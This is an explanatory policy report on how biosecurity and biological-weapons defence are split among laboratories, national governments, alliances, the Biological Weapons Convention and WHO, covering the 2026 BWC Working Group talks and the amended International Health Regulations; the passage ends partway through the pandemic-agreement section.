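# Sharing responsibility for biosecurity between national agencies, alliances and global bodies

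## Who is responsible for biological defence at each level

Biological defence means preventing people from causing disease outbreaks, whether deliberately or through carelessness, and limiting the harm when outbreaks happen anyway. Much of this work overlaps with responding to natural epidemics, since both need hospital wards and vaccine factories. No single institution is in charge. University safety committees, companies that sell DNA, health ministries, armed forces, military alliances, the World Health Organization (WHO) and a disarmament treaty each cover part of the job, under separate laws and with separate funding. Governments have argued for decades over who should do what, and AI systems that help design biological molecules have made the question more urgent.

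*Biosafety* means measures against accidental exposure or release during legitimate work. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, recount a small failure of it: in 2016 a graduate student at Washington University, alone in a high-containment laboratory, pricked her finger while working on a vaccine against the chikungunya virus, and reported the accident only after she had fallen ill and received a diagnosis. *Biosecurity* means measures against the deliberate or unauthorised making, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents, such as staff vetting and checks on buyers. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) treats the two as a continuum, because the same inventories and access controls serve both. (Farmers and ecologists also use the word "biosecurity", for keeping out invasive species and managing modified organisms, which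 is a different subject.)

*Biodefence* is how a state or group of states detects, withstands and responds to a biological attack. Knowledge, equipment or software is *dual use* if it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. For example, research on how a virus escapes immunity can help both vaccine designers and attackers.

### Four tasks that no one body can do alone

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of American policy, describes biological defence as a cycle of prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and long-term recovery. Grouping the last three stages together gives four tasks: prevent, detect, attribute and respond.

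For prevention, suppliers of made-to-order DNA have to do the *synthesis screening*, which means checking both the sequence and the buyer, because only the supplier sees an order before it ships. But only a government can force less careful suppliers to screen, and it can't force suppliers in other countries. WHO warns that very strict regulation in one country might send projects, jobs and funding to places with little oversight.

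The American wastewater surveillance system covers about 42 percent of the population and has given four to seven days' warning before a surge of patients, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. It tests mainly for known pathogens and cannot detect new or engineered ones. It also does not help with outbreaks that start abroad, where early warning depends on a foreign government's willingness to report. The International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report serious outbreaks to WHO, have no enforcement mechanism.

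Attribution means establishing whether an outbreak was deliberate and who caused it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk and killed about seventy people, but investigators could not attribute the deaths to a laboratory accident until nearly twenty years later. The FBI did not name a culprit for the 2001 anthrax letters until 2008. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that such an inquiry requires early samples, a clear picture of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference material to compare with the agent. Health, security and emergency staff all want the early samples for different purposes, and there are seldom enough for everyone.

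During a response, a vaccine has to pass from a manufacturer to a regulator, then to a health ministry that buys it and the clinics that inject it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, wrote that biodefence presents challenges that "no single agency can address alone". The Heritage Foundation's *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy* quotes this line and describes a field of more than twenty federal agencies. Coordination among them remains poor. HSToday's *FEMA’s New Administrator Could Help Close the Biological Preparedness Gap*, an opinion piece from August 2026, counts 83 unimplemented GAO recommendations on public health emergencies.

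### What each level may order, and who pays

The usual division of labour looks roughly like this.

| Level | Prevent | Detect | Attribute | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and companies | Review experiments, screen DNA orders | Test and sequence samples | Keep records and reference strains | Make vaccines and medicines |
| National agencies | License, inspect, punish | Run surveillance, notify WHO | Conduct police and intelligence inquiries | Direct emergency services, buy and distribute supplies |
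| Regional bodies | Train staff; in the EU, make common law | Pool members' data | Lend experts | Coordinate neighbours |
| Alliances and coalitions | Align export controls | Share intelligence | Compare evidence, accuse jointly | Lend forces and supplies, impose sanctions |
| Global bodies | Ban weapons, require national laws | Receive outbreak reports | Investigate alleged use | Advise and coordinate |

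At the lowest level, an institution has authority only over its own activities. WHO's guidance gives the central role to an institutional biosafety committee, a review group inside the university or company, which can decide with the funder whether a risky experiment goes ahead. A company may also refuse a customer. Private standard-setters, such as the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which works on the misuse of DNA synthesis, can publish good practice for firms to adopt voluntarily. Few biological AI models have safeguards against misuse so far. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, puts the share at under 3 percent. The institution normally pays for its own precautions, and WHO asks national authorities to help with the cost.

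National governments can enforce biosecurity rules by licensing and inspecting laboratories and by fining or imprisoning offenders. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 forbids individuals to possess controlled biological equipment and sets penalties of up to 10 million yuan. The United States relies more on its funding of research. Georgetown University's CSET research centre finds that American oversight mainly reaches federally funded work, which leaves gaps around privately funded laboratories. Taxpayers fund biological defence at the national level, but the money often comes in bursts. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe emergency appropriations that arrive too late to build the surveillance needed to detect the threat.

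Regional bodies mostly advise, train and lend people. The European Union is the exception because it can make law that binds its members, but it too often works through assistance, and outside its borders it has to. For example, *WHO Laboratory Biosecurity Guidance 2024* (EU CBRN CoE, 2026) records that the EU's centres of excellence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks supplied an expert from their Southeast Asian operation to help write WHO's laboratory guidance. Member states fund the work of regional bodies, along with a common budget in the EU's case.

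An alliance or coalition has only the powers that its members agree to use. NATO, for example, decides by consensus, and its members own nearly all the forces and laboratories it would call on. The Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the EU align their export controls on materials that could serve a weapons programme, is not legally binding; each participant puts the shared list into its own law and pays its own customs officers. Such groups can still matter a good deal, since a common export list, for instance, makes it harder for a buyer refused by one country to find a supplier in another. A *multilateral defence system* is a more ambitious arrangement in which several states jointly deter, detect or respond to attack through a standing alliance or a shared stockpile.

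Global bodies can impose duties on nearly every state but have almost no way to enforce them. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges governments to pass laws that keep biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the weapons and has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), but it has no inspectors. The International Health Regulations, which bound 196 countries in 2024, require states to assess their own readiness each year, while outside evaluation is voluntary. The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, using experts and laboratories that member states provide. As of late 2024, three secretaries-general had opened inquiries under it, all into chemical weapons. New duties take a long time to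 agree. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO calls legally binding, dates from May 2025, but states are still negotiating its annex on exchanging pathogen samples for a share of vaccines. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

Funding at this level is very uneven. Patrick and Barton put the BWC's 2023 budget at $2.1 million, with four permanent staff, and note that two-thirds of its members paid less than $1,000 a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, had $387 million and about 2,500 staff, while the chemical weapons inspectorate had $83.5 million and 500. WHO is much larger than the BWC's office but relies heavily on donors, who may have their own purposes. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, for example, financed the laboratory guidance that WHO publishes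 for the world's health ministries.

### Why arms control, health and defence grew apart

Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole, and its arms-control part came out of war. After the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it had little effect on what states did. Japan tested cholera and anthrax on prisoners, and the United States and the Soviet Union both built biological weapons programmes. President Nixon renounced the American programme in 1969, and the BWC followed. Diplomats negotiated both treaties, which apply to governments. The BWC allows a state to hold a dangerous agent for protective or peaceful work but not for hostile purposes.

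Public health law has different origins, in trade and travel. The IHR's stated aim is to control the international spread of disease while avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". A health ministry needs to know what the disease is and how fast it is spreading, but it can do most of its job without knowing who, if anyone, started it. Defence ministries, by contrast, prepared for the agents that enemies had been known to favour. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues observe that the American attribution system developed around anthrax and ricin. Scientists also regulated their own work. In 1975, the year the BWC took effect, some 140 researchers, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and drew up voluntary rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms.

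Each community involved in biological defence acquired its own laws, ministries, budgets and habits of secrecy. This separation was tolerable as long as it was clear what kind of event had occurred. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* argues that it increasingly hinders the cooperation that AI and biotechnology now require.

An engineered outbreak could involve several agencies at once. Suppose that patients in one city fall ill with a virus that no laboratory recognises. Doctors need samples to treat them. If the outbreak is a crime, the police need the same samples as evidence, with a record of everyone who has handled them. Military commanders want to know whether a second release is coming. Diplomats who might one day accuse another state need proof that they can show in public, but intelligence services may have classified it. They all have to start work before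 anyone knows whether the outbreak is natural, a crime or an attack by another state, and finding out may take years. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute more than six years on. International responsibility also depends on the cause. Patrick and Barton point out that WHO is strongest on natural outbreaks, whereas the UNSGM exists to investigate alleged weapons use, so a government that is unsure of the cause will not know which to call.

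### The lowest level able to do the job

Dividing responsibility for biological defence raises the question of *subsidiarity*, the principle that a task belongs at the lowest level able to do it. The principle has a long history in Catholic social thought and is included in the EU's treaties. It makes some biological defence tasks easy to assign. A laboratory should control its own freezers, because it knows what is in them. A promise by every state to give up biological weapons has to be an agreement among states.

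Subsidiarity leaves a task to the lowest level able to perform it, but national governments may not be able to. In the 2021 edition of an index that NTI cites, 178 countries scored below 50 out of 100 for systems to prevent deliberate biological events. If an outbreak in one of those countries can spread to all the others, that is an argument for moving the task to a higher level. But the higher level may be no more able. The BWC's four staff could not take over the inspection of the world's laboratories even if every member asked them to. Subsidiarity therefore usually splits a task between levels, with one making the rule, another enforcing it and a third paying for it.

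AI has reopened the question because the old division of responsibility assumed that dangerous capability was mostly in state programmes, which a treaty among states could address. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are putting such capability within reach of new actors. How far that has gone is disputed. Either way, a company in one country can release a model that people use in all the others, so one government's rules, or lack of them, have effects well outside its borders. Officials and scientists have responded at several levels. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes an American government reviving biosecurity work years after cutting it. Scientists at the International Dialogue on AI Safety, in London in April 2026, asked states to coordinate synthesis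 screening internationally. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures under the BWC should cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that in December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told BWC members that their treaty has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance.

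There are six competing views on what to do next. Some people would strengthen the BWC, while others would build on WHO and its reporting rules. A third group would rely on defence alliances and coalitions of willing states. A fourth would leave enforcement to national laws held to common standards. A fifth wants international rules on access to *biological AI tools*, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. The sixth favours agreement among a few major powers. Sceptics of this approach include Lewis (2026), who in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* considers calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

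The disagreement is largely about four questions. How much does AI add to the biological threat, and for whom? Can anyone verify a ban on weapons made from the same ingredients as medicine? Which tasks need every country to take part, and which can a few countries do alone? Would health, security and diplomatic institutions act together if an outbreak might be an attack?

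## The case for a stronger Biological Weapons Convention

Supporters of a stronger Biological Weapons Convention would place its ban above national laws, export controls and laboratory rules. Their first argument is that all 189 members, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, have accepted the same prohibition. Alliances and export-control groups usually leave out the countries their members distrust most. A government that accuses another of making biological weapons is in a stronger position if both have accepted the ban.

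Critics often call the treaty weak because it has no organisation behind it and no formal verification. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the meetings in Geneva, the analyst Richard Guthrie accepts both points but notes that biological weapons never spread as many people feared fifty years ago, and he gives the BWC a major part of the credit. Nobody can prove this, since armies may also have found the weapons unreliable, and the Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk was running four years after the treaty took effect. Still, almost no government now claims a right to have such weapons, and the treaty's supporters want to keep it that way.

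Supporters of a stronger treaty say it lacks mechanisms to keep it up to date. Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told members at the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in March 2025 that twentieth-century instruments must be able to meet today's challenges. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that the treaty's future depends on whether efforts to prevent catastrophe can keep pace with biological innovation.

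### What members have promised

Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons or equipment for delivering them. It applies what analysts call the *general purpose criterion* rather than listing forbidden germs. Everything relevant to the treaty is prohibited unless its holder has a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, a vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax but not tonnes of it.

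CBW Events points out in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion extends the ban to pathogens and toxins that nobody has yet discovered. Article I therefore covers a virus designed with AI as soon as it exists, without an amendment. It also covers agents that attack crops, livestock or materials, the wider range of threats that Khotcholava wants new measures to address. But the criterion makes legality depend on purpose, which an inspector can't determine by looking at a fermenter.

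Article III forbids members to transfer such weapons or agents to anyone, or to help anyone make them. Article IV obliges each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. The BWC therefore reaches private actors, such as a student or an AI company, through their governments and does not bind them directly. Each government chooses its own laws for this purpose, so supporters see national rules as a way of carrying out the treaty and not as an alternative to it.

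Article X gives members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and requires that the treaty not hamper their economic or technological development. Many developing countries see the treaty as a bargain in which they gave up a class of weapons and expected access to biotechnology in return.

Articles III and X can conflict. An exporting country may refuse to sell a fermenter because it suspects a weapons programme, and the buyer may call the refusal a breach of Article X. Earlier review conferences, where members examine the treaty every five years, endorsed both positions. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), these conferences told members not to use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers, but also called for effective national export controls. Articles V, VI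 and VII deal with consultation, complaints and help for victims, respectively.

### Four staff and an annual questionnaire

The treaty's only permanent office is the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. Members created it in 2006 with three full-time staff and agreed in 2022 to add a fourth, but only for 2023 to 2027. The unit organises meetings, runs databases and helps governments that ask for advice. It has no power to inspect laboratories or judge whether a member is complying.

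The unit's most useful service may be preserving institutional memory. In August 2026 delegates noticed that earlier conferences had asked members to report on Article X "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. They compared the text in the other five official languages and concluded that it meant every two years, which a 2018 document from the unit supported.

Members also exchange information through *confidence-building measures*, a set of forms agreed in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Each year a government is supposed to declare its high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, relevant laws, unusual outbreaks and any past weapons work. Well under half the members submitted the forms in a typical year in the early 2000s, and about half did by the early 2020s. Nobody checks the forms, and a government that submits none faces no penalty.

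The Working Group's draft tries to increase the number of returns by making the forms easier to complete. The support unit would train officials and coordinate a network of volunteer experts, and a government unable to complete a full return could submit one in stages. Members would also review the forms every five years. Supporters like these measures because they are cheap and would show which countries need help. The measures would do little about a government that is hiding something, since it can give false answers.

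Scientific advice is even more limited. Article XII requires review conferences to take account of new science, but these are held only every five years. In between, members meet for three days a year, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Diplomats learn much of what they know about new technology from side events before work or over lunch. The August 2026 programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing on AI and biological risk by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. A think tank organised the briefing, which ran from 9:00 to 9:45 on a Thursday. Other sessions covered AI tools for implementing the treaty, which the United States and Germany presented, and mirror biology, the study of possible organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

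*UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes similar discussions convened by the UN's disarmament research institute. These events are probably worthwhile, but they depend on someone offering to hold them, and nobody has to turn what the experts say into advice for the members. Diplomats also move on to other posts. Various organisations taught delegates how scientific advice works before 2022, but Guthrie estimates that perhaps a handful of those delegates were still taking part by February 2026.

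### The Working Group and its sixty days

In December 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. Negotiators had spent much of the 1990s on a binding protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, describes the new group as the end of a 21-year deadlock.

The group has seven topics:

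- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness
- organisation and finance

The Convention's working group received fifteen meeting days a year for four years and must report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. It decides everything by consensus, so any member can block a text.

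States at the 2022 conference hoped for a result by the end of 2025. The seventh session ended in December 2025 without one, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, called an extra session for February 2026. To make time for it, the August meeting was cut from two weeks to one.

In Meyer's draft report, green marks text agreed in the formal meeting, yellow marks text agreed only in informal talks, and square brackets mark disputed wording. About 60 per cent of the draft was green or yellow when the February session opened, and 75 per cent when it closed. On the last day of the August session, the support unit put the figure at 93.5 per cent.

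The draft is further from completion than that number suggests, because the number measures only the quantity of text, and a dispute over two words can hold up a whole institution. In August Meyer compared the work to climbing in the Himalaya, where the last steps are the problem. Members have also accepted the green passages only provisionally, and none of them has to stand by any passage unless they agree on the entire document.

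### A science body and a cooperation fund

The two main proposals are a mechanism for scientific advice and a mechanism for international cooperation. Their details come mostly from the October 2025 draft, which delegates have since amended in places.

The science mechanism would have two standing bodies. Every member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad survey of the topics before it. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 specialists would then study the same topics at two three-day meetings and produce findings and recommendations. These specialists would come from universities, research institutes, industry and defence organisations, and would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The mechanism could add a temporary working group of up to 15 people for a narrow technical question.

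Members' compulsory dues would pay for the regular meetings and for the committee's travel, so that experts from poor countries could attend. Temporary groups could also draw on donations. The October draft proposed adding three staff to the support unit to serve the mechanism.

Both standing bodies would report every year. In August delegates agreed that the Review Group's annual reports would go to the members, and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. Experts would adopt their reports by consensus but could record minority views, so one dissenting scientist would not necessarily stop the rest from reporting their findings. The mechanism could only advise. For example, it might warn that a new kind of AI model had made a dangerous task easier, but it could not order any country to regulate the model.

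Governments would apply to the cooperation mechanism for money and help with projects such as laboratory training, diagnostic equipment, disease surveillance or new biosecurity laws. A Steering Group of twenty states, chosen for regional balance, would meet for up to four days a year to assess the applications and recommend a package. All members would then meet as an Advisory Group, for up to a day during their annual meeting, to approve or reject the package as a whole. A state with an application under discussion would not take part in that decision.

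Dues would cover the Steering Group's meeting, but the projects would depend on a voluntary fund. The draft also encourages recipients to contribute to a project's cost, at 5 per cent for the least developed countries and small island states and 10 per cent for others. Each recipient would file a final report on its project. The Steering Group would report on the programme and the fund every year and give each review conference a longer assessment.

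The science mechanism would therefore have a secure income for its core work, while the mechanism that matters most to many developing countries would depend on donations. India reminded delegates in August that all members were originally meant to pay into the fund, and that contributions had become voluntary only in the search for consensus. Neither proposal is likely to pass without the other, and delegates have even reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other.

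The rest of the package is more modest. The October draft would have made the support unit's fourth post permanent and raised its staff to seven, but in February delegates left the number blank until they knew how much new work there would be. Members would adopt five-year budgets and continue exploring whether to create a dedicated organisation. They would also set up another working group on verification, which would report to the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

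### What divided the August session

At the August meeting, delegations objected to passages they had already accepted in informal talks, starting with the first yellow paragraph in the document. Meyer ended the opening day early and told everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. At a later meeting, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair asked for compromise and for "no more my capital wants, my delegation wants". Small groups then took over most of the work, and the talks went better.

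**Sanctions and export denials.** Guthrie considers this probably the hardest issue. Diplomats call it *unilateral coercive measures*, meaning mainly economic and trade sanctions. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, and exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to refuse. According to the United Nations transcript, India, which led the talks alongside Norway, told the closing meeting that the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany had been on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other.

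The two sides agreed on a paragraph on transfer restrictions after India and Norway recast it to recall what earlier conferences had said. They then got stuck on the draft's statement that the Advisory Group "should" produce a factual report on cooperation. The United States, with German support, preferred "may", and Iran wanted "will". Cuba also wanted to change "challenges" to cooperation to "obstacles". The wording mattered because a compulsory annual report on obstacles would give countries under sanctions a regular occasion to complain about them.

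The United States objected to letting the cooperation fund take money from anyone other than the treaty's member states, while every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands was particularly concerned about excluding the European Union, which is not itself a party to the BWC, and warned that it was unlikely to give money if the EU could not. Guthrie writes that the Americans did not explain their concerns clearly and seemed to have changed their policy.

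Delegates also disagree about what donors should get in return. Under the October draft, a state or international organisation that gave a tenth of the fund's target could observe and address the Steering Group, while a foundation or company would have to give a fifth. Some delegates thought this gave funders too much influence, and others feared that funders would not pay without it. Russia objects more generally to observers speaking at BWC meetings. Canada and South Africa, which led the talks on the fund, reported no agreement.

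The Tianjin guidelines are a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, named after a Chinese city. The United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentions them, and Russia objected. Iran suggested that the group "take note" of them. China replied that earlier drafts had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

Members disagree about whether the new mechanisms should need unanimous consent for their own decisions, and whether the annual meeting of members may make substantive decisions or must leave them to the review conference every five years. On the last afternoon, Pakistan presented a small group's compromise on part of the science mechanism. Russia asked for brackets around an entire paragraph because it touched on the principle of consensus, and Germany responded by asking for brackets around the words "by consensus". Russia then preferred to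 return to the chair's original version, and Pakistan withdrew its text for that paragraph, all within a few minutes.

The United States was also the only delegation to refuse language on fair geographical representation among the science experts, and in February it had tried to remove references to gender. Spain, Panama, Cuba, Togo and Uganda resisted softer wording on the final day. Uganda has frequent outbreaks, and its delegate said it would be shocking for experts to discuss them without people from the places affected.

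Delegations did settle some disputes, including one over the confidence-building forms. Russia had wanted any revision of the forms to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad. Peru drafted a compromise, and Iran and the United States both asked for more time. By evening only Australia was still hesitating, because its delegation had been too small to follow all the groups at once. It then messaged the chair to accept the text, and the paragraph was agreed.

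### The December session

The group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days left. Secretary-General Guterres addressed it by video. According to The Brussels Times, he pointed out that the treaty has no science body, no verification and no dedicated mechanism for cooperation. *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes his central complaint that "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it." He urged delegates to agree on their report that week so that the review conference could adopt it in 2027, and asked governments to give the new mechanisms enough staff and money.

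The talks were still unfinished when the session began. UNODA gives the session's dates as 7 to 11 December, and the annual Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December. That meeting has to choose dates for the review conference, whose approval the Working Group's recommendations need. Meyer suggested in August that some decisions should take effect at the 2027 conference. Otherwise, members might only begin a process there and wait until 2032 for results.

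Ambassador Bencini, who was leaving Geneva, was hopeful of a deal but warned the August session that without one "the whole process risks imploding" and that members would be back where they were in 2021, before the group existed. Guthrie also doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks that might produce nothing.

### Can one state block everything?

Critics of this approach object that a treaty acting only by consensus can do no more than its least willing member allows, and the Working Group's history gives them plenty of evidence. Guthrie concluded in February that just a few delegations were holding up progress. Before the August session, Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent meetings. Their ministers had met a week earlier and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

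The August record shows that the United States was alone in its position on donors and on geographical representation. Any government can use the veto, and which one does so varies by subject, so replacing one hostile delegation would not solve the problem.

Defenders of consensus say it is the basis of multilateral work. They are partly right, because a majority could vote for inspections but could hardly carry them out in a large country that had voted against. Meyer's own definition of consensus is a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with, and the 2022 conference did find one in very poor political conditions. Guthrie adds that negotiators make their final compromises only when time is short, though some talks have failed because too much was left to the last few days.

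Other supporters accept consensus for the treaty as a whole but want to rely on it less in daily business. Scientific reports could set out disagreements without resolving them. The draft would let a temporary expert group go ahead if no member objected within a set period, which spares governments a meeting but still lets any one of them block the group. The annual meeting could also take over decisions that a review conference failed to make, as it did in 2017, when it adopted a programme of work for 2018 to 2020 after the 2016 review conference could not agree on one. These reforms are sensible, and the science reports in particular would be hard for one country to suppress. But members have to adopt the reforms by consensus too, and the dispute between Russia and Germany in August was about this.

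A more drastic response is to move some of the work outside the Convention. Guthrie has heard individual delegates, though not whole delegations, wonder about using the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Investigations of alleged use would fit within it, as would scientific advice for the investigators. The Protocol also has no counterpart to the Convention's Article X, so nobody would have to balance a science body against a cooperation fund. It has no standing institutions, and willing governments might be able to design some without waiting for the rest.

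The move would have serious drawbacks, however. The Protocol covers use in war, whereas the BWC also bans making and possessing the weapons, and only the BWC obliges governments to stop private people from doing so. Developing countries would have less reason to take part without the offer of cooperation. The Protocol could be a reasonable fallback for investigations if the December talks fail, but it could not replace the BWC as the overarching agreement.

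## The case for building on the World Health Organization

A second group of officials and scientists would put most of the effort into finding outbreaks early and containing them, with WHO at the centre, because a weapons ban does not help patients who are already ill. They argue mainly that the first steps are the same whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Somebody has to notice an unusual cluster of patients, identify the pathogen, trace contacts and start work on tests and vaccines. Natural outbreaks also give the system regular practice, whereas a network that existed only for attacks might go untested for decades.

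This view is now sometimes argued in terms of defence. In October 2026, speakers at the World Health Summit in Berlin urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence" and fund it as national security, according to *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The appeal makes sense while health and aid budgets are shrinking, but the drug makers' trade federation co-hosted the panel, and its members would sell many of the products such funding would buy. Sassmannshausen notes that diseases crossing from animals to people still cause most outbreaks. Supporters of this view count that in the proposal's favour, because the money would be useful even without a biological attack.

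### How an outbreak reaches WHO

The International Health Regulations define disease as an illness that could cause significant harm to people, "irrespective of origin or source". A government must therefore report an engineered virus on the same terms as a natural one, without having to work out first which it is.

Each country designates a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When hospitals or laboratories report something urgent, national officials have 48 hours to assess it, using a decision chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. Smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza always require notification. For other events, officials ask four questions:

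- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and then keep sending laboratory results and case numbers. A cluster of deaths from an unknown virus would meet the test on the first two questions, before anyone knew how it spread.

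A government may prefer to keep quiet because an announcement can reduce tourism and exports. WHO can therefore act on reports from other sources too, such as doctors, newspapers or a neighbouring state. It asks the government to confirm the event, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government declines WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

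The WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is a *public health emergency of international concern*, meaning one that is extraordinary, threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but can declare an emergency even if the country objects. Nobody can overrule a member of the Biological Weapons Convention in this way. The declaration comes with temporary recommendations, for example on border screening, which governments are free to ignore.

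An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested these arrangements in 2026. By mid-August the country had 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths, and the disease was spreading faster than in any earlier Ebola outbreak, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). Tedros admitted that the epidemic "had a big head start". The deadlines in the regulations begin only when officials have something to assess. The Congolese health minister suggested that infected people stay at home longer because this Ebola species, Bundibugyo, has less distinctive early symptoms. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

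Uganda did much better than Congo. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, and the committee praised its rapid control of the virus. The two countries have the same reporting duties, so the difference must have other causes, probably the size of the outbreak each faced, the strength of local health services and the fighting in eastern Congo. At the end of November WHO (2026) called for better security for the response and faster research. No vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo had been approved when the epidemic began, and doctors facing an engineered pathogen would probably have none at the start either.

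### The 2025 amendments and who rejected them

Governments agreed on amendments to the regulations in June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must now also have a national authority to coordinate the regulations across its government. That could matter in a suspected attack, when a health ministry's focal point would have to deal with the police and the army.

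Developing countries obtained new language on equity and a requirement that WHO help countries get health products in an emergency. They had wanted a new fund, but got a mechanism for coordinating existing money. A new committee of member states will discuss how well countries apply the rules but will have no power to enforce them. Governments rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency. Such an alert might have been useful in the early days of an unexplained outbreak.

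The procedure for amending the regulations is unusual. According to South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, amendments bind every member state that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, in this case 19 July 2025. Eleven states rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they planned to withdraw their rejections afterwards. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States had political objections, mainly about sovereignty.

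The American rejection is odd because the United States started the process with its own proposals in January 2022. The State Department and the health department sent the formal rejection in July 2025 (RNZ, 2025). Tedros replied that it was based on "inaccuracies" and that American negotiators had helped write the text (Health Policy Watch, *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*). Still, the opt-out procedure let the rest of the world go ahead, whereas a consensus rule like the one in the BWC talks would have prevented it.

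### A pandemic agreement without its annex

The World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement covers prevention, research, manufacturing and supply, and needs ratification by 60 states to enter into force. No state has ratified it so far, because it cannot open for signature until the assembly adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

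Under the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, countries would provide samples and genetic sequences in return for a share of the resulting products. Cullinan (2026) describes the central promise in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*. During a pandemic, manufacturers would donate at least 10 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests, and reserve another 10 per cent for WHO at cost.

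Access to samples and genetic sequences is the more important half of the bargain for biological defence, because scientists need one or the other to design a test or vaccine for a new agent. The country where the first patients fall ill may be the only one that has either. Poorer countries want a guaranteed return before they promise to share, largely because of what happened to them during COVID-19.

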